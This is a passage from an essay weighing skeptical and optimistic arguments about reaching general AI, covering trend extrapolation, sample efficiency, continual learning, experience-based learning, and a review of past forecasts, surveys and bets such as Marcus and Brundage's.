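In year 5, the curve with the low ceiling has reached a quarter of its ceiling but is only about 25% below the others. With measurements as uncertain as METR's horizons, nobody could tell the curves apart from that one value. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. It has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

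The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long a trend will last when its causes are unknown. If the present is a random moment in the trend's lifetime, there is a 50% chance that the trend will last at least as long again as it already has. METR's data begin in 2019, so the rule gives even odds of another seven years. At the current doubling time, that would bring the horizon to about ten million work weeks, and it isn't clear what a single task of that length would be. The rule also leaves out what we know, including that spending can't double seven more times. It is more reasonable to expect the growth to slow well before seven years have passed, but several more doublings could still happen first, and a few are enough to turn a work week into most of a year.

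A trend can also continue after the method that started it stops improving. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, which looks like the top of an S-curve, but its models kept getting better because reinforcement learning had begun to improve rapidly. Pretraining then started to improve again. A series of S-curves can look like one long exponential as long as new ones keep starting. Nothing guarantees that they will, so a forecast that extends the line is partly a bet on ideas nobody has had yet. A skeptic who predicts that the line will bend at a particular point is betting that no such idea will arrive in time, and needs to support that prediction by calculating where the ceiling is.

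### Whether learning gets harder as knowledge grows

Mukunda gives a reason to expect the curves to bend: "The more you know, the harder it becomes to learn even more." The physicist Paul Dirac said in 1975 that second-rate physicists had easily done first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, whereas first-rate physicists now struggled to do second-rate work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found a similar pattern in computer chips, where doubling the density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

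Mukunda adds that AI has done best in fields with plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers, such as mathematics, programming and weather forecasting. Intelligence helps less with the problems that remain. A cancer treatment, for instance, needs trials on living patients, who take years to respond. If a drug takes four years of thinking and six years of trials, even a system that thinks infinitely fast would finish the project only 1.7 times as fast.

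The chip example supports the argument less than it seems to, because chips kept getting denser for decades as the industry hired enough researchers to make up for the growing difficulty. Harder problems slow progress only if research effort doesn't grow as fast as the difficulty, and AI systems that do research could add a great deal of effort. Mukunda mentions a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought that includes both effects. In the model, returns fall as software approaches its limits, but there is still a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one.

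Much of the argument also concerns how quickly AI can change the world rather than how intelligent it can become. The physicists Dirac described as struggling were no less intelligent than their predecessors, and a human scientist has to wait as long as an AI would for the results of a cancer trial.

Slow feedback could still limit ability itself, because nobody can give a model a million practice attempts at a task whose outcome takes five years. People face the same delay, yet they become good doctors or investors after far fewer cases. To match them, a network would have to apply judgment learned from tasks with faster feedback, or learn much more from each experience than current training methods allow.

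## Whether such systems can keep learning from experience

Many researchers who accept the results of 2026 now object more narrowly that current systems are highly skilled but learn badly after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning (acquiring lasting new knowledge and skill while in use) a "huge huge problem". OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems".

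The objection combines three complaints: networks need too much data, their weights stop changing when people start using them, and they learn about the world mainly from text people have written. A developer could fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. DeepSeek's flagship model trained on 33 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as many. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training sets into years of a child's listening, at 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would need 730 years to hear GPT-2's training text and about three million years to hear DeepSeek's.

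Part of the gap exists because the model has more to learn than a child learning to speak English, including tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages. A fairer test trains a network on only as many words as a child encounters and checks only what children learn from them.

Since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have trained language models on at most 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning design in the first round beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words, on the organizers' tests of grammar and language understanding. The winners made up for the shortage of text with more computation. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes that winning entries go through the text hundreds of times. Gradient descent can therefore learn a lot of English grammar from as many words as a child hears.

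The models in *Baby Scale* (2026) were trained on transcripts of videos recorded with individual children between 6 and 36 months old. As the data grew, they did acceptably on grammar but improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. That isn't surprising, since a transcript of "Look at that!" leaves out whatever the child was looking at.

Children also get better at learning. Frank (2026) found this in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* by fitting a model to vocabulary records for 1,841 children. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, every month of listening adds the same amount of evidence, and if κ is higher, later months add more. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a one-year-old has a 1% chance of saying "ball", the chance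 at age two would be 2% with κ = 1 and 94% with κ = 10.6. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child can say "ibex" the day after hearing it at the zoo.

Frank also trained networks of the GPT-2 design on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed around 1, so their word learning never sped up. Children's may speed up because their brains mature, or because they use the words they know to work out new ones. A large language model can do something like the second, because it can use an invented word correctly after reading one definition. But Frank points out that models usually develop this ability only after training on far more words than any child hears.

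### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

Perhaps a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel answers in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small for this. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied something compact, such as a good learning rule, useful drives or a helpful initial structure.

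*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues that shows how a small head start of this kind might work. They first trained a network on 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns, each produced by a different hidden rule that the network had to infer to predict the next token. The network then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this training. Training first on ten times as much web text helped less.

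A large amount of sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent either. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times the text that the largest language models of 2024 had trained on. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) points out that most of those bytes are repetitive, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. People who are born blind miss almost all of this data and are just as intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in fewer words than hearing people do.

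The brain's size doesn't explain much of the gap either, if the Chinchilla formula holds. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, more than any language model has weights, and larger models learn more from each token. However, unlimited weights would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by only 0.083. The loss from too little text could then have risen from 0.163 to 0.246 without making predictions worse, so Chinchilla would have needed only about a quarter of its text. For a model with the ideal balance of weights and text, unlimited weights would reduce the text needed to about an eighth. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how far computation could replace data and achieved a similar reduction, to about a fifth, by using larger networks, repeating text and combining several networks.

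Comparisons on single tasks can also exaggerate human learning. In a study by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when the researchers disguised the ladders, keys and monsters. Their speed had depended on knowing what ladders and keys are for. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also cites EfficientZero V2, a network that plans with a learned model of the game. After two hours of play per game, its median score on a set of Atari games was 1.29 times the human baseline, though it did badly at games with rare rewards.

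These corrections narrow the gap but don't close it. Nobody has trained a network to adult competence on the data a child gets, so a skeptic can fairly say that something is missing. It might be a different learning method. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to work on the problem and would consider replacing gradient descent. But according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, learning rules modeled on the brain have so far done no better than backpropagation.

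The gap matters a lot under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which concerns how efficiently a system learns. It matters less to a company because, as Patel says, a wasteful training run can pay for itself over billions of uses. Patel objects instead to how much help models need with each new skill. AI developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each new kind of work, whereas a trained programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language.

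### Why the weights stop changing

Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it, but they usually don't, partly because millions of users share one set of weights. If every conversation changed those weights, one person's secrets or mistakes could appear in another person's answers, and earlier safety tests would no longer apply to the model in use.

Further training can also erase older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned from one example that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. It is then trained only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is 0 in this example, changing w₂ doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves w₂ at 1 and raises w₁ to 3. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and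 −1 would fit both examples, but gradient descent missed this solution because the loss no longer included the old example.

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to keep old examples in the training data. Another is to limit how much training can change the weights that matter most for old skills, but too much protection keeps the network from learning anything new. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces this trade-off, the stability–plasticity dilemma, to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

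Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on for 2,000 pairs. Accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77%, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. The team prevented most of the decline by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. Ordinary training therefore fails when it goes on long enough, but the modified method still uses gradient descent.

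Some newer systems combine such remedies into a loop. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026), a language model reads sections of the manual for the programming language Lua and writes practice programs. It predicts each program's output four times, then runs it. If any prediction is wrong, the program joins the training set. The system then trains a fresh adapter, a small set of added weights, on every program collected so far, so the loss still includes the earlier ones. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes a test on programs it hasn't trained on.

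The loop depends on an interpreter that always gives the true output, and an assistant in a law office has no equivalent. It would have to decide which experiences to learn from, and a wrong lesson would stay in its weights.

### What a prompt or a set of notes can replace

Models with frozen weights can still learn a good deal within one task. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt containing a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The best agents on the ARC-AGI-3 games also learned the rules without changing their weights.

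Notes can carry such knowledge into later tasks if the model finds and uses the right ones. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a failure in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. Newer models will probably handle notes better, according to the post, especially if developers train them to. A good set of notes may be as useful as human memory for facts, preferences and procedures, and more exact.

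Skill is harder to write down. Reading a surgeon's complete notes doesn't teach a person to operate. The Kalamang language has new words and grammar, but they mostly describe things already covered in the model's training, such as houses and fish. Learning a field whose concepts are also new may be a different problem.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that frozen models can't do this. His 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* starts from systems like AlphaZero, which improved over millions of games as its weights changed, and from people who grow into experts over twenty years. The argument runs roughly as follows:

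1. In real continual learning, a learner's weights change over a very large number of steps that build on one another.
2. Imitation training teaches a transformer to predict what such a learner does, and then freezes the transformer's weights.
3. To go on improving as the learner would, the frozen transformer would have to simulate all those changes in its activations.
4. No practical transformer can do that.
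5. So a transformer can imitate what a learner knew at some point, but not how the learner would go on learning.

For example, a language model might imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying a new branch of mathematics, without being able to imitate his learning during that month.

To explain the fourth step, Byrnes imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks into the prompt and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because the ideas build on each other. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student learns these ideas over weeks, and each one changes her brain, but the model has to work through all of them within its fixed number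 of layers, and again for every token.

One reader replied that the model could write itself a simple explanation of a matrix and build on it in later passes. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such explanations, so the model's notes would only add more of them.

This answer seems too strong as a claim of principle, since writing out each step makes the bookshelf problem easy for a transformer. Byrnes accepts that written steps let a model do any computation, but he doubts that this would amount to understanding or be practical. So the remaining dispute is whether training produces models that can write and use such notes for a new field.

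There is some evidence on each side. The team behind talkie, a 13-billion-weight model trained only on text from before 1931, ran a test close to Byrnes's experiment, using the programming language Python. In one success shown in *Introducing talkie*, the prompt contained example functions, including one that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. But even with 100 attempts per problem, models like talkie did far worse than models trained on the web. *Meet talkie-1930* (2026) quotes the team as saying that the models are "slowly but steadily improving at this task with scale". Byrnes's critics would expect slow improvement, though copying a function and changing one sign is far from mastering programming.

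*Learning to Learn a Language* goes further by training its network on artificial sequences instead of real text, so anything the network learns about a language comes from its context. This counts against the idea that a model must have learned the basics in training, but predicting text is much easier than building on what a textbook teaches.

The 2026 proofs further challenge Byrnes's position. His post cites a consensus among mathematicians that language models had not invented useful new concepts. Since then, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has introduced a kind of code that surprised a specialist, and Claude spent weeks building on its own intermediate results to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the weights stayed fixed during that work, as they do in normal use, then a model can get far into new mathematics by building on results it has written down. But both proofs started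 from fields covered in the models' training, so neither is a clean version of the linear algebra test.

Byrnes proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers have trained transformers on recordings of other networks learning to play games, and some say the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes suspects they only picked up the strategies in the recordings. To find out, researchers could cut off the recordings while the recorded network is still improving and see whether the transformer goes on to invent better strategies. In the discussion, the main defender of this research withdrew the example he had offered. Another reader reported limited evidence against Byrnes's suspicion: a small network trained to imitate 50 rounds of learning on a simple gambling task kept learning until round 100.

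Even if Byrnes is right, his argument only counts against freezing a model's weights and hoping that imitation will make up for the lack of further updates. He warns readers not to infer that language models are unintelligent or can't reach superintelligence. He also expects someone to eventually build a real continual learner, and thinks its code may well use gradient descent.

### Learning from consequences

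David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data can take AI only so far. They think agents should learn mainly from what happens when they act. They imagine a health assistant that follows a person's sleep and activity for months or years and learns from the results of its advice instead of from an expert's opinion of it. In an interview with Patel that year, Sutton said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen.

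That criticism fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. But most of the experience models get from reinforcement learning comes from computer tasks that last hours or days, and it ends before the model is deployed. Silver and Sutton want streams of experience that last for years, though the system they propose is still a trained network, as AlphaZero was.

LeCun objects to predicting tokens because, he argues, people never write down most of what they know about the physical world. He thinks a machine should learn it from video. Predicting every pixel would be hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, so LeCun's networks predict a summary of the scene that leaves out such details. In 2025 his group at Meta trained one, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move a cup, the system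 predicts the results of several actions and selects the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

Dreamer 4, also from 2025, used a similar idea in the computer game Minecraft. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it learned to predict the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play, practiced inside its own predictions, and collected diamonds without practicing in the real game. When it was given the key presses for only 100 of those hours, it still learned most of how actions affect the game. Both systems learned by gradient descent, so if LeCun is right, developers are training networks on the wrong task.

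In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland argues that computers can't become generally intelligent, a claim that would cover all of these systems. His reason is that much human knowledge is tacit, a view he takes from Hubert Dreyfus, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. People acquire this knowledge through a body, a childhood and a culture, and Fjelland argues that computers are not in the world in this sense.

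Tacit knowledge was a serious problem for programs that needed explicit rules, but a network can learn to recognize a face without anyone stating how. Fjelland is aware of this, but argues that deep learning finds correlations, whereas people learn about causes by intervening in the world. Agents and robots now intervene too. Fjelland could reply that a robot still isn't in the world as a person is, but he would then have to explain what a robot that senses, acts and learns from the results still lacks, and why general intelligence needs it. Children with spinal muscular atrophy who never walk generally develop normal intelligence, so a fully active body isn't necessary. However, these children grow up among people who care for them, and no AI system has had anything similar.

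The complaint about experience is strongest for robots. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas networks trained on millions of hours of demonstrations can't yet handle complex, open-ended tasks. The person uses the same motors and cameras, so the machinery isn't the main obstacle. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that practice and human corrections had more than doubled its robots' speed on some hard tasks, such as making espresso. These robots also use networks trained by gradient descent, but they learned a few jobs through repeated rounds of training.

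Patel also gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The teenager already has 16 years of life experience, so it's unfair to compare those hours with a company's whole collection of driving data. In the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning program explores virtual worlds, videos and books for the equivalent of 18 years and then gets 30 hours in a car. He says no existing program could learn to drive that way. The post's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving, which is still several hundred times as much practice as a person needs.

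### Whether a missing method means a long wait

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the common view that general intelligence must be far away if, as the skeptics claim, it requires a new method. He uses Lindy's Law, which works like Gott's rule for trends. If the last comparable advance came T years ago, the chance that the next arrives within t years is t/(T + t). The transformer appeared nine years ago, so this gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

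The new method might then mature quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and the necessary data centers now exist. Alexander also suspects that several candidate methods already exist, and that companies will try them as soon as the current approach stops producing improvements.

A skeptic's best answer is that an important advance may not be the one that's missing. The result also depends largely on the starting date. Counting from 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting, the same rule gives only a 25% chance of a solution within the next 12 years. If two advances are necessary, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time is about 6%.

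Existing data centers may not help much either if the machines lack experience that takes years to gather. Developers could avoid some of this delay by running many robots or assistants at once and combining what they learn, which people can't do with their brains. This would help most with skills that copies can practice separately, and least when each lesson depends on the outcome of the last.

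Neither clock reflects how much effort now goes into the problem. Far more people work on AI than in 1989, and investors are paying some of them specifically to reduce the need for data. Decades without a solution also don't show that the solution is complicated. As Byrnes argues in *Foom and Doom 1*, a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. Patel, one of the strongest proponents of the objection about learning, still wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that he expects AGI within a decade or two.

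## How skeptics' and enthusiasts' predictions have fared

Patel's "decade or two" is one of many forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and the dates given in some older ones have passed. Such forecasts bear on the arguments because events can test an argument only if it rules out some outcome. A single proof by a network trained on text would refute the claim that such networks can never prove a new theorem, but no result could count for or against the claim that networks lack "real understanding" unless the person making it specifies something they therefore can't do.

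An outcome should move an observer toward the side that thought it more likely, by an amount that depends on the ratio of the two sides' probabilities. Suppose a skeptic gives an event a 2% chance and an enthusiast gives it 40%. If it happens, the odds in favor of the enthusiast's view rise twentyfold, but if it doesn't, the odds in favor of the skeptic's view rise by a factor of only about 1.6.

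### What skeptics expected

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus expected chess programs to stall because digital computers couldn't zero in on the interesting part of the board. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 counts against that argument, at least for chess.

Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 a month later, ChatGPT in November and GPT-4 the following March, so the title was wrong as a forecast. Marcus has since said he mainly meant that more training data alone would not stop models from inventing facts and reasoning badly. This narrower claim has held up better, as results on the ARC puzzles showed for reasoning.

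In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. But predictions that something won't happen soon are easy to get right. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, a prediction that it won't arrive next year would have a 95% chance of being correct, even if the reasoning behind it were wrong.

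A 2022 forecasting tournament provides a fairer test, because the participants gave probabilities and didn't grade themselves. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. On three other AI tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 7% to 20%, and the experts 21% to 44%.

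The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a program that extended the current trend. The Olympiad result is therefore a reason to distrust low forecasts of AI test scores, but a much weaker reason to distrust superforecasters about everything.

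Even people who expected rapid progress were often too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) grades many forecasts, including his own. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030, on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, because he thought that coming up with new ideas might be much harder than solving hard exercises. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee such results, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

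### What enthusiasts expected

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1958, with Allen Newell, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39. Dreyfus was also wrong about chess, but he was too pessimistic. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, which had not happened by 1985.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton's conclusion about the profession doesn't follow from his forecast about reading scans, because radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for decisions.

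Elon Musk has been wrong about more than one date. In 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus publicly disputed the forecast, and an investor offered to raise the stakes of a bet against it to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus had offered Musk a $500,000 bet against his view that AGI would probably arrive by 2029 (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Musk took neither bet.

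AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses and one hit among the predictions it has settled. The misses include the forecasts by Hinton and Musk, and another that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The anonymous website deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't typical of enthusiasts. Todd judges the leaders of AI companies less harshly. He thinks someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well over the past year and a half. Todd had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't neutral, but he gives the numbers behind his verdict.

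The enthusiasts' best example is a story that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted, year by year, how AI would develop, including popular chatbots that intellectuals would consider shallow. Its dates were sometimes too late. It had AI matching experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, judges that the scenario has held up surprisingly well. One good scenario is limited evidence, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers now remember the one that came closest.

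Kokotajlo later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, though revenue has grown faster than it projected. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The enthusiasts on this list were most accurate about what models would be able to do and least accurate about when machines would replace people. Skeptics did better than enthusiasts on that timing. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

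### A skeptic who grades himself

Rodney Brooks, who compared today's AI to aircraft that can't reach the Moon, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the technology arrives early, so it does test a skeptic's view, but slow progress always counts as success.

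In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well and were slightly too optimistic overall. This seems right about robots. He had predicted that, no earlier than 2025, a lab would demonstrate a robot that could carry a package from a van to inside a front door, and he had still seen nothing close to it. He had also thought companies might deploy a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic because language models still lacked a suitable memory.

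His grade for language models is more generous. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But language models are a form of deep learning, so they don't fit the prediction's original wording.

The wording matters for driverless taxis too. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo seems to offer one already. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks replies that companies had promised cars that drive themselves, whereas Waymo's staff send instructions to cars that get stuck. He has a point about what companies promised. For another prediction, that 50 US cities would not have such services before 2028, he now counts Waymo's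 kind of service as driverless, which makes the prediction easier to refute. Because he published the wording in advance, readers can dispute his grades.

### Whether skeptics move the goalposts

Enthusiasts often complain that skeptics name a task that supposedly requires real intelligence, then dismiss it once a machine succeeds. Skeptics usually reply that success can show the test was poor, and sometimes it does. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been the wrong test.

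A bet about pictures led to a similar dispute. In June 2022, DALL-E 2 often mixed up the parts of a scene. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander thought better models would soon fix this. A reader called Vitor replied that the fix required an internal world model and seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as general intelligence. Under the terms Alexander describes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best model available on June 1, 2025 would get five descriptions and make ten pictures of each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three descriptions, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

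Alexander declared victory after three months, but professional graders accepted only one of the five. In January 2024 they accepted two. On the agreed date in 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and the judge ruled for Alexander.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus concedes the bet but not that AI had mastered composition, the ability to build a whole scene correctly from its parts. The descriptions used in the bet had been online for three years, so developers could have trained on them. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row at a new scene that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. Alexander had found a failure too, when a fox was supposed to carry or wear too many things at once. Alexander compares this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, and considers the difference one of degree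 rather than kind.

Marcus is right that five familiar descriptions are too few to establish a general skill. But the result counts against Vitor's argument. If drawing these scenes required general intelligence, then general intelligence had arrived by June 2025. If it hadn't arrived, Vitor was wrong about what the task required. A skeptic can fairly replace a test that turned out to be poor, but has to give up the reasoning that made it seem good. After several such replacements, an observer should put less trust in the skeptic's judgment of what machines can't do without general intelligence.

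Skeptics can answer the complaint by fixing the next test in advance, and Marcus has done so. He predicted that failures of composition would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He also made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
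- do the same for a new novel
- write newspaper-quality biographies without invented facts
- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write a Pulitzer-caliber book with little or no human help
- write an Oscar-caliber screenplay with little or no human help
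- make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery with little or no human help
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At these stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91%. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

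The results on the ARC-AGI-3 games and the proofs in Lean suggest that AI is close to completing at least two of these tasks, though the judges will decide. AI can miss only two, so it must produce at least one of the book, the screenplay or the discovery. One reader pointed out that few people could do any of those. AI could fail and still be as capable as a well-educated adult, the standard Hendrycks and colleagues use, so a win for Marcus wouldn't settle whether AGI had arrived.

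### What researchers say when asked

Surveys of experts show less agreement than headlines suggest, partly because they ask different questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is one of the largest, and VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* summarizes its results. Todd cites a survey from December 2024. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published its own survey in March 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from a panel surveyed repeatedly.

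| Survey | Respondents | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same survey | When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Survey cited by Todd, 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | When will AI solve an open problem like those with a Millennium Prize? | About 2054 |
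| AAAI, 2025 | 475, mostly academics | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 | Panel of experts | Will AI solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040? | 60% chance |

In the AI Impacts survey, the forecasts for when machines could do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, although an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Either the researchers surveyed had not thought the question through or they pictured something different when they read "occupation". Either way, anyone who quotes 2047, the date for tasks, as the experts' date should include the wording of the question.

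The AAAI result, which skeptics often cite, shows that most of the researchers surveyed doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough for general intelligence. But the survey question didn't define "current approaches", which have changed since then, and it didn't cover timing. A respondent could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting a new method within five years.

The mathematics forecasts are the easiest to check. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI's models solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, two months later. The typical researcher in the 2024 survey was off by almost thirty years. The panel's forecast fits what happened, since 2026 is before 2040, but its question was easier because AI only had to help.

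Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers could have that preference for many reasons, so the figure is weak evidence about whether present methods will produce general intelligence.

The most aggressive forecasts of November 2026 come from Kokotajlo's group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. The definition covers AI research alone, so a system could meet it without being able to do everything an educated adult can.

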